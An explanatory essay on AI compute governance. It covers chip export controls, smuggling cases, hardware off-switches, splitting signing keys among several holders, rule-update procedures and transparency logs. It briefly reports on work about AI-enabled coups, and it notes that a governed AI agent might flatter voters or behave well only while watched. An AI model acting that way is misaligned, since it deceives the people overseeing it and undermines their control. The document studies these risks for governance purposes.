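On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published figures that make the problem look closer. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this really bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring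 compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that the independent testing organisation METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

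Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending is consistent with that. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold each year. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $174 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest presumably pays for experiments, abandoned attempts and answering customers' questions.

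These facts are consistent if discovering a good method takes far more compute than using one. Chip controls would then slow down people who have to make discoveries themselves much more than people who can copy them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. A gap of that size is a respectable result for a government that wants to stay ahead, but only a delay for one that wants nobody to build a certain kind of model.

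Defenders of chip controls can reply that small operators benefit less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold over a decade, but finds that the gain could be as little as 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations. Most of the measured progress came from switching to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that switch helps mainly in large runs. This is a good reason not to apply one rate to everybody, but the chip in the example above performs 10¹⁶ operations in 25 seconds, so the finding is weak evidence about somebody with 1,000 smuggled chips.

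Lowering the threshold would keep the controls relevant for longer. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation start at 10²⁵ operations, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The November export rule lets a foreign data centre rent up to 757 H200s to Chinese companies before its suppliers need a licence. At the same speed as before, 757 chips would coincidentally perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year. A regulator who took Anthropic's advice would therefore want to watch clusters that BIS currently allows without a licence.

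Counting operations can also mislead, because models are trained differently. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan compared figures in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 after the first stage of training, but scored lower on an index of overall ability, at 137 against 149. A limit on the first stage alone would have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

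Keeping chips scarce can prevent a dangerous model from being trained, but it can't do much about copies of one that already exists. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs may run on only a few, and that the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. The United States also gave up one way to control those copies when, as Morrison Foerster points out, the November rule removed the export classification for model weights.

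### Seeing misuse and stopping it

New chips pass through few hands at first, since nearly all of them depend on TSMC and three memory makers, but they pass through many more after they leave the factory. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of hardware to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), one order was for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million buys roughly 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips at eight to a server. If they had all been H100s in one data centre, they could have finished a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 11 months. Some were older A100s, which would have taken longer.

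In a larger case than Lui's, prosecutors in March accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The co-founder pleaded not guilty.

Chinese firms have also gained access to advanced chips without smuggling. For more than two years before the November rule, companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them out to Chinese firms, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. A CBS News investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States have leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Together with Huawei's chips and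 better algorithms, these routes support the substitution objection, which holds that people denied one source of AI capability will find another. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

Export controls can still be worth having even if some chips are smuggled past them. Smugglers charge more, offer no warranty and may disappear with the money, and a buyer who gets 8,500 chips this way might otherwise have bought 80,000. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. It would add limits on large training runs, checks on cloud customers and restrictions on how people use finished models, because evading all of these at once is much harder. But it also notes that most of the companies that would apply these extra controls are American or Chinese,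 so there would be fewer independent decision-makers than controls.

Detecting misuse requires staff as well as laws, and BIS seems to be short of staff. WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) describes heavy staff turnover and some licence applications that have waited more than a year, although the normal limit is 90 days. One current and two former employees said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, screens every application personally because he fears a wrong decision. Kessler also hears exporters' appeals, so the authority given to one office has come close to resting with one person.

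BIS can point to enforcement results. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that the bureau made 1,786 checks on goods after shipment in the 2025 financial year, and that penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But those checks covered every kind of controlled product and were spread across 73 countries, an average of about two a month in each.

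The better reply to the capacity objection is Barnett's view that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding old ones. A small staff could watch a few factories even if it could never visit every warehouse in Malaysia. On this view, BIS's weakness is a reason to keep the supply chain narrow and to doubt any plan that requires officials to judge what thousands of customers are doing.

Software could do some of that judging. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95% accurate at recognising AI training from signs such as power use. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs a week, of which 100 are large training runs, and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other 9,900 jobs. If the company stopped every flagged job, about five in six of the jobs it stopped would not be large training runs. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically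 tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work.

### Whether the power will serve safety

Export controls show that the power to refuse chips can have little to do with safety. They restrict what China can buy but not what a laboratory in California can train. The US government has also used the licences to bargain over trade and to collect a 25% tariff. Defenders could say that motives don't matter much if the effect is useful, and that a government trying to weaken a rival will at least take enforcement seriously. But such a government would attend to safety only where that also helped it against the rival, and it could trade the controls away in the next negotiation.

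Officials can also put pressure on the companies. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang six days after saying it did not intend to. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that President Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them". The board mentioned only input from "senior levels" of the government. A company that listens to a president about its own chief executive might also listen to him about a customer. Companies can influence officials too. Huang had earlier persuaded the government to let chipmakers sell some chips to China.

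Economists call it capture when an industry steers its own regulator. Established companies may support rules that burden newcomers. Barnett proposes limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and having them rent from the cloud instead. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also send customers to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Barnett worries about the opposite kind of capture, in which AI companies use their growing wealth to lobby against any restraint. Companies don't always argue for their own advantage. Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold it recommends might bring more of its own models under regulation.

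*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines the most extreme abuse of concentrated control, which is using AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and could fail if enough of them refused. A leader would no longer need their cooperation if AI systems did this work and obeyed only him or her. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. An operating-licence key could give a group that access. If licences lasted a week, a leader who held the key could renew those of loyal organisations and let all the others lapse.

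The same key might also stop a coup. If a general or a laboratory director had gathered chips for one, an honest key holder could shut the chips down, whereas nobody could if control were widely spread. But the plotters in Davidson and colleagues' scenarios are heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies, who are the people best placed to get hold of the key or give orders to its holder.

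### States that refuse another country's off-switch

The sovereignty objection is that a state may reject a chip because a foreign power could switch it off, even if that power never has. If enough states reject such chips, the key holder controls fewer of them than an ordinary exporter would have supplied. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that suspicion alone can produce this effect.

A small model shows when refusing would make sense. A country values a year's work by a locked foreign chip at 100, and by a slower rival chip without a lock at 60. In a serious dispute with the key holder, computing would be worth ten times as much, but the locked chip would be off. If the chance of such a dispute is *p*, the choices are equal when

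100 × (1 − *p*) = 60 × (1 − *p*) + 600 × *p*,

which gives *p* = 6.25%. Below that, the country should buy the locked chip. If the rival chip improves until an ordinary year's work is worth 80, the break-even chance falls to 2.4%. So a key holder keeps its customers while its chips are far ahead, and loses the nervous ones first as rivals catch up. Each threat to use the switch raises *p* for every country that is watching.

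The best reply is that most buyers have no other supplier. Huawei can't yet supply the world, and countries that buy Nvidia's chips already depend on American export licences. An off-switch might get them more chips if it made the US government confident enough to allow sales. This argument is persuasive for the next few years but weaker over the decade or so that a locking scheme would need. Ansari cites an estimate that wide deployment would take four years on top of development, which gives other countries plenty of time to invest in alternatives. Chatham House already sees national AI projects as a response to American unpredictability.

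Washington can also penalize countries that refuse to cooperate. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that, under the November rule, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them. That may persuade a country that exports a lot to the United States to comply, but it does little to calm fears about depending on Americans.

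States have accepted intrusive controls when they got something in return. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. A buyer who accepts a one-sided off-switch gets nothing comparable in return.

A lock on AI chips would add little to the dependence of the many countries that have no such chips, because people there rent computing from abroad and a provider can already cut them off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions, the sites from which providers rent out computing, in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had sites with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 GPU-equipped regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The researchers call places with no GPU-equipped regions "Compute Deserts".

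A country's main alternative to buying answers from a foreign AI company is to download an open-weight model and run a small version on ordinary servers. A rule that every processor must check for an approval signature would remove that option. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models would push users towards unofficial channels that nobody monitors. Although the price of answers from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, a country that buys them from a foreign company still depends on that company and has to send it data.

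The sovereignty objection therefore differs between countries. Brazil or India could threaten to buy elsewhere, which gives a key holder a selfish reason to act responsibly. A country with no GPUs cannot make that threat, so for its citizens the objection is about fairness, and a key holder could ignore it with little consequence to itself.

### One key, four holders

Suppose a million chips in 30 countries accept licences signed with a single key, and each licence lasts seven days. On the same morning, the key holder receives three messages. An informant reports that 5,000 chips belonging to a large customer are in a country that is not allowed to have them. The president of the country where the key is kept asks the key holder to stop the chips that serve an opposition party, six weeks before an election. Staff at a foreign laboratory warn that the laboratory is ten days from completing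 a model they consider dangerous.

The table gives a guess at how four possible holders would respond.

| Holder | The missing chips | The president's request | The dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Tempted to look away | Might give in | Could act in time |
| Ministry | Would act, perhaps slowly | Would probably obey | Could act in time |
| Treaty body | Would ask to inspect | Would probably refuse | Might still be debating |
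| Court | Would wait for a case | Would probably refuse | Would want more proof |

A vendor knows its customers better than anyone. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, about 17 months before Commerce blacklisted the company, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. But a vendor loses revenue whenever it finds a problem. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to smuggling. Giving a vendor the key makes it more likely that valuable customers will get away with violations and that the vendor will use the key against buyers who are considering a competitor.

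A ministry has no sales to lose, and it can use police and intelligence reports. But a president could dismiss a minister who refused a request and have a replacement sign within hours. The harms from a ministry are more likely to be political. It might punish opponents, pressure foreign countries in unrelated disputes, or spare a domestic laboratory that the government regards as a national asset.

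A treaty body would be harder for one president to command, and states that distrust Washington might accept chips under the body's control, but it would be slow to act. In the third case, a chip that renewed its licence just before a refusal would run for another seven days, so the key holder has only three days to decide whether to have every chip stopped before the model is complete. Governments rarely agree on serious matters that quickly. If they deadlock, the outcome depends on a rule written years earlier. The dangerous run would finish if licences renew by default, and a million chips would stop if they lapse by default. Ansari suggests that such a body aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of making it impossible. That aim would be better suited to a body that inspects than to one that holds a key.

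A court would make the president give reasons and let the opposition party answer them. But judges have no inspectors to look for missing chips, and they tend to act after the harm is done. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, about a year after the first of them took effect. A court could hardly examine a million renewals every week, so it would probably let a computer approve them all unless a judge ordered otherwise. Chips would then rarely be shut down wrongly, but the court would often intervene late. The court would also belong to one country, and owners in the other 29 might not trust it with their chips.

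The holders most able to stop the laboratory in time are also the most likely to do what the president asks. One could still argue for speed, because a court can switch chips back on after a mistake, whereas nobody knows how to verify that a laboratory has deleted every copy of a model. But an election can't easily be undone either, and an opposition party that gets its computers back in the seventh week didn't have them when it needed them.

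## Splitting the authority among several key holders

None of the four holders in the last example handled all three messages well. They could instead share the authority, so that a chip accepts a signature only if several of them agree. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested this for the riskiest training runs. Regulators, auditors or an international body would hold digital "votes" and "vetoes", and chips would start a run only after every party had signed. Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, work in a similar way. Nobody has built such a system for AI chips. Ansari rates it speculative, the lowest of four grades, and says it is unclear who would choose the signatories and what would happen if one of them didn't answer.

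### Three ways to split a key

In the simplest method, called multisignature, each holder has a complete private key. With five holders, for example, the chip stores all five public keys and might require three valid signatures before it accepts an instruction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a short program that hashes the new firmware and goes through the signatures, skipping any from an unknown signer or from someone it has already counted. It approves the firmware when the count reaches the required number. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar checker with three key holders and 1,000 decisions in each test. The checker rejected every decision with too few signatures and caught attempts to count one holder's key twice.

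With multisignature, nobody has the whole authority while signing, but somebody has to put the list of public keys into the chip. A person who swapped three of the five keys for their own at the factory would control that chip from then on. If the list is in firmware, anyone who can sign new firmware without the other key holders can replace the list later.

Secret sharing keeps a single key but splits it into pieces called shares. For example, the toy private key from the opening section, 7, can be split so that any two of three holders can recover it. The key is the starting height of a line that rises by 4 at each step. The first holder gets the height after one step, 11, the second gets 15 and the third gets 19. If the first and third holders meet, they can work out that the line rises by 8 in two steps, or 4 per step, so it must have started at 11 − 4 = 7. One holder alone can't tell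 where the line started, because lines from any starting height can pass through a single point. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the key. If the rule requires three holders, the line is replaced by a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Secret sharing has a single point of failure at two moments. Whoever splits the key knows all of it, and the computer that later combines the shares to sign something holds the whole key. If malware on that computer copies the key, the thief can sign alone from then on. This risk is tolerable for a backup that may never be needed, like the recovery shares for the DNS root key, but harder to accept for a key used every week.

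A threshold signature avoids this by never putting the key together. In our example, the key 7 is split into 3 and 4, and each of two holders gets one number. To sign the fingerprint 8, the first holder works out 8³ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The second works out 8⁴ = 4,096, which leaves 4. Anyone can then multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, which leaves 2. This is the same signature the maker produced alone in the opening section, and neither holder has revealed their number. With keys of a realistic size, nobody could work out the 3 from the 17.

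*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a method that lets any k of n holders sign together, using Schnorr signatures, a different family from RSA. In the first round, each participating holder commits to fresh random numbers. In the second, each produces a share of the signature, and a coordinator combines the shares. The coordinator can't forge a signature but can stall the signing, because it chooses who takes part. The method can also run without a single coordinator. The greater risk is in creating the key. The paper leaves this step outside its specification, but for completeness it describes a version in which a "trusted dealer" knows the whole key while handing out the shares. Holders can avoid relying on a dealer by generating their shares jointly.

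A threshold signature looks like an ordinary signature from one signer, so a chip needs only one public key to check it. Threshold signatures would suit the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which wires the public key into the silicon, because several holders could share the private key without any change to the chip. But that design needs too many signatures for people to make by hand, so each holder's share would be on a server that is always connected, where it is easier to steal than a share on a smart card in a safe.

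The signature also hides who signed. With multisignature, an official who approved a shutdown can't deny it later, because anyone can check their signature. Proving that someone did not sign is harder with either method. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, it would probably take evidence from every device that contains that person's key.

Quantum-resistant signatures are harder to split. Someone signing with ML-DSA, the American standard, produces a candidate signature, checks it using the secret key, and starts again if the check fails. A group has to make this check jointly without revealing its members' shares of the key, which takes extra rounds of messages. *TALUS* (2026) proposes doing that work in advance. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) found that no earlier scheme that kept to the standard was practical for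 quorums of 9 to 32 signers. That would be a problem for a treaty with dozens of members but not for a council of five. *Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (2026), a survey, notes that the standards process covers only ordinary signatures. Multisignature avoids the difficulty because each holder signs in the usual way and the chip counts the signatures.

Several holders could also share a key that unlocks a finished model. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody can release the model until several parties jointly decrypt it. This wouldn't stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it internally.

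### Quorum arithmetic

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n key holders can authorise an action. Blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves fewer than k holders to approve it. With a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders can authorise an action and any three can block it. With a 5-of-5 rule, all five must agree, so any one of them can block it.

Suppose each share has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. Under 3-of-5, a thief needs three, four or five shares. The chance of getting them is

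10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three of the five holders, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. Separately, suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed. Deadlock means that fewer than k holders can sign.

| Rule | Holders needed to authorise | Holders needed to block | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance of deadlock |
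|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of five holders to sign makes both theft and deadlock about 43 times less likely than with a single holder. Requiring all five to sign practically rules out theft, but the holders would fail to sign almost one time in four.

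If the key holders deadlock over a new rule, the old rule can stay in force, but if they deadlock over renewing operating licences, chips stop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. This approach, the 1-of-5 rule in the table, protects owners well because all five states would have to refuse before a chip stopped. It is weak against smuggling, because a thief needs only one of the five keys, and one friendly government could license every smuggled chip.

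### When five holders act as one

The figures in the table assume that the risks to the holders' shares are independent. Suppose instead that all five keep their shares in the same model of security module, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every share. Under 3-of-5, the chance of theft rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures would lower that only to about 1%. Buying modules from several suppliers would reduce the risk more.

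Having several holders in one jurisdiction can be worse. If three of the five holders are in one country, and there is a 5% chance that its government will order them to sign something improper, the scheme is about as risky as having a single holder. The government could also block a signature by ordering all three not to sign. It would not need to steal any keys, and its orders might even be lawful.

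Holders with the same employer have the same problem, as the Clipper chip's two escrow agents did when both answered to the president. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each state send several independent representatives who could vote differently, but expect states to push them to vote as a bloc. A chip can't detect this kind of influence. The checker that doesn't count Alice's key twice would still accept keys from Alice and Bob if Alice were Bob's boss.

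A more detailed rule could help, such as a chip that requires three signatures from three different countries. If three of the five holders were American, one Dutch and one Japanese, the Americans could no longer authorise anything alone. But they could still block everything, because without them only two countries could sign. With one holder from each of five countries, no government would have more than one vote. Even then, some governments can pressure others. The Match Act, for example, would have American officials pressure the Dutch and Japanese governments.

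### How FlexHEG would change its own rules

A group that shares authority must also agree on how to change the rules. FlexHEG's guarantee processors would enforce a ruleset, such as a limit on the size of training runs. In the most basic of the update procedures Aarne and Petrie describe, a few major states or groups of states act as "approvers", and all of them must sign any new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a set time, for example three months, so that owners can't keep using an old one. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current ruleset.

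Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C, and the current ruleset expires on 31 March. A and B want to lower the limit on training runs, and C refuses.

| Procedure | What happens on 31 March |
|---|---|
| All must approve, no extensions | Every chip locks, including A's and B's |
| All must approve, any one can extend | C extends the old rules, and can keep doing so |
| All must approve, any two can extend | The old rules continue if A or B joins C; otherwise every chip locks |
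| Two of three votes | The new limit applies to everyone, including C |
| All must approve, with a guaranteed baseline | Chips fall back to small clusters and workloads approved earlier |
| Ratchet | The old rules continue, because updates can only loosen them |

Requiring every approver to agree makes it hard for one group of states to use the rules against another, but it also means the approver least worried about a risk decides when the group acts on it. Adding approvers makes this drawback worse and slows negotiations, which is a problem when AI develops quickly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat.

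Expiry dates could tempt one approver to coerce the others. If C secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, it could refuse every update and let its rivals' chips stop. Extensions remove that threat, but they can be abused too. Suppose an extension takes only one signature, and all three approvers agree to a stricter ruleset. C could then secretly sign an extension of the old ruleset for a hidden data centre, and its chips would accept it because they can't detect that a newer ruleset exists. Requiring two signatures would stop C from doing this alone, but A and B could then threaten to let everyone's chips lock unless C gives them what they want.

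Chips could also report which ruleset they are running, although an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so the approver couldn't sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

Voting avoids giving every key holder a veto. States could have different numbers of votes, and even a large company might negotiate one. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a similar rule for the software that governs an AI system and compares it to a parliamentary majority. But a majority could pass a ruleset that slows a type of chip used mainly by one country, or force a leading developer to share its technology. Large states would therefore probably insist on enough votes to block a decision. If passing a rule takes seven of ten votes, a state needs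 four to block it. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, the total votes minus the votes required, which would be three, but the other seven votes would then be enough to pass the rule.) States might still accept majority voting if none of them knew who was likely to be outvoted.

Vetoes may also be desirable, since one could argue that AI research with global consequences should need the consent of every major power. Aarne and Petrie think this could work if chips for research were separate from chips that run finished models, so that a veto would stop new development without cutting hospitals off from the models they use.

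The guaranteed baseline makes a failed negotiation less damaging. C could reject the new rules and keep using its chips for small projects and approved models. But a major state would probably not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely, and early versions of the hardware may not support a baseline.

A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, could suit the aftermath of a serious accident. Governments might ban all large workloads at first, then add exceptions as they learned which were safe. Owners wouldn't have to fear harsher rules later, since they could decline any update they disliked. For the same reason, governments couldn't force owners to install security fixes, and couldn't lower the limit on training runs if better algorithms made smaller ones dangerous.

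*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would let an update change who may approve future updates and how many votes each kind needs. It suggests requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Changing the list of approvers should need at least as many votes as the most serious kind of update. If three votes in a five-member group were enough to change the list, three members could remove the other two and then approve any update themselves. Even a high threshold would not protect a member whom all the others want to remove. A permanent ban on discriminatory rules would help, but nobody knows how to write one precisely enough for a chip to enforce.

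Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement in which chips only verify compliance would probably be more stable than one in which they enforce a ruleset. With verification alone, a side that caught the other cheating could respond immediately. Under an enforced ruleset, the honest side might be stuck with its restrictions while the cheating side got ahead.

### Hardware from rival blocs

Splitting control of the signing key doesn't help if one country built a back door into the hardware that checks the signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would have both processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs didn't match. A back door in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same one. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the chip as long as they believed the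 blocs weren't colluding.

This is a 2-of-2 rule built into hardware, with the same weakness as other rules that require everyone to agree. If each processor had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, about 2% of the devices would lock by accident that year. Cost is less of a worry, since Aarne and Petrie think an increase from 5% to 10% of the device's price would be acceptable. Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, which they could protect with two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc.

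Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would have every reason to make enclosures that the other couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this to the guarantee processor, because the bloc that built it could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

Rivals could also share the record-keeping. At present, Nvidia supplies the certificates that show whether a chip is genuine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list of the chips' public keys. Anyone could then compare the lists to see if one party had added a fake chip or left out a real one.

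### Two proposals from 2026

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that slowing a chip, revoking its licence or restricting its location should require authorisation from several parties, so no single government, vendor or regulator would control enforcement. Rules would lapse unless the parties renewed them, and civil society organisations would have formal seats and the right to challenge decisions. The proposal does not specify how many parties there would be or how many would have to agree.

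The number of required signatures matters because key holders revoke an operating licence by ceasing to sign it. The paper cites the 2024 idea that chips should run only when several parties have signed. But if every party must sign, any one of them can stop a chip by refusing, which is the unilateral power the paper's proposals are meant to prevent. If five parties want revocation to take three refusals, they have to let chips run with three signatures.

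Chandra and colleagues would let the people affected by an AI agent decide whether it runs, through the token vote described earlier. Each side adds up the square roots of its members' contributions and squares the total to get its score. Five supporters giving 4 tokens each score 100, and one objector giving 36 tokens scores 36, so the supporters win by 64. Starting an agent takes a larger margin than keeping it running, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off. Suppose it takes a margin of 50 to start and 20 to continue. If one supporter drops out, the supporters' score falls to (4 × 2)² = 64 and their margin to 28, which is enough for the agent to continue but not to start. If a second supporter drops out, the scores are tied at 36 and the agent stops.

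This vote can't end in deadlock, because an agent without enough support doesn't run. The danger is that apathy could stop a useful agent, if its supporters forget to vote and a few objectors remember. The multilateral proposal could easily deadlock if governments disagreed, so it would need a rule for whether chips keep running in the meantime.

Collusion threatens both. Governments could trade favours, with one voting to cut off another's rival in return for help elsewhere. In the token vote, the objector could split the 36 tokens equally among four fake accounts. Each would give 9, and together they would score (4 × 3)² = 144, enough to beat the supporters. Four real people working together could do the same. Chandra and colleagues assume that some outside system will verify identities and prevent collusion, so the result depends heavily on whoever runs that system.

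Capture could happen in several places. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that companies might gain influence over an international body that regulates them, and seats for civil society would only partly offset this. In the token vote, the agent might win over the people voting on it by flattering them or behaving well only while they are watching. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. Their system also gives a safety certifier a veto. The certifier sets a limit on the agent's computing budget that no vote can raise, and can stop the agent however many people support it. Chandra and colleagues suggest that representatives of the voters could share the licence-signing key, which would at least prevent one person from ignoring the result.

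The two proposals suit different decisions. Chandra and colleagues limit theirs to agents that affect a definable group of people in mostly reversible ways, such as one that allocates a city's resources or manages a shared scientific computer. They exclude weapons and anything that could cause catastrophic harm. A training run that might produce a dangerous model would need something closer to the multilateral proposal.

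### The four holders vote

In the example of the million chips with seven-day licences, suppose the vendor, the ministry, the treaty body and the court each hold a key and would respond to the three messages as guessed in the earlier table.

If each licence needs three of the four signatures, any two key holders can stop a chip by refusing to sign. The vendor and the ministry could stop the dangerous training run in time. But if both gave in to the president, they could also shut down the opposition party's chips six weeks before the election. Both are probably in the same country, which might make it easy for the president to pressure them.

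If each licence needs only two signatures, it takes three refusals to stop a chip. The opposition's chips keep running because the treaty body and the court go on signing. If those two also keep signing for the laboratory's chips while they debate and wait for proof, the laboratory finishes the dangerous model on the tenth day. To stop the 5,000 missing chips, the ministry would need one other holder to refuse under the first rule and two others under the two-signature rule.

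The holders could combine the two rules. A chip would normally need three signatures, but after a week without a licence it would need only two for the next year. Any two holders could impose a one-week pause, and a longer pause would take three. The opposition party would lose a week of computing instead of six. The laboratory would also lose a week, during which the treaty body and the court could decide whether to join the refusal. However, smugglers who left their chips idle for a week would then need to steal or buy only two keys.

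## Checking the authority itself

People who share a signing key can still agree on a bad decision, and outsiders may never learn of it. An authority is accountable if somebody can demand reasons for its decisions and impose consequences for bad ones. It is verifiable if an outsider can confirm what it did without relying on its own account.

An authority can keep verifiable records without being accountable for its decisions, or be accountable without keeping such records. Suppose a licensing office stops 400 AI chips that belong to a newspaper by not renewing their licences. In one country, the office publishes every decision in a record that it can't secretly alter. The newspaper can prove that the office renewed everyone else's licences, but no law obliges the office to explain, and no court will hear the case. In another country, a parliamentary committee can question and dismiss the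 office's director. The director says that the newspaper forgot to apply, and the committee has no records to check this against.

Both cases have rough counterparts today. Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but its customers couldn't make it explain why. Congress can question BIS about export licences, but the public waited at least six months for the official records of this year's approvals.

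### A log with four entries

A transparency log lets outsiders verify what an authority has signed. Suppose the licensing office has issued four licences, with the hashes 4, 9, 11 and 6. The log combines them in pairs to make a hash tree. To combine a pair, this toy version doubles the left number, adds the right one and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33.

```
          29
        /    \
      17      28
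     /  \    /  \
    4    9  11   6
```

The log signs and publishes the top number, 29, called the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies the same structure for website certificates, with a real hash in place of the toy recipe.

The owner of the third licence, 11, can now check that it is in the log. The log sends two numbers, the neighbouring 6 and the 17 from the other branch. The owner works out 2 × 11 + 6 = 28, and then 2 × 17 + 28 = 62, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. That matches the published root, so the licence is in the log. The owner doesn't need to see the first two licences. Even in a log with a million entries, the proof takes only 20 numbers.

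If the office later changes the third licence so that its hash becomes 12, the right branch becomes 2 × 12 + 6 = 30 and the root becomes 31. Anyone who kept the old root will notice. (With the toy recipe, the office could hide the change by also lowering the fourth hash from 6 to 4. With a real one, finding such a combination is infeasible.)

Adding legitimate entries also changes the root, so the log must come with proof that entries were only added. If the office issues two more licences, with the hashes 3 and 10, the hashes combine to give 16. The new root is 2 × 29 + 16 = 74, which leaves a remainder of 8. Someone who remembers the old root, 29, needs only the 16 to confirm that the new log begins with the same four licences.

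### Why the log needs watchers

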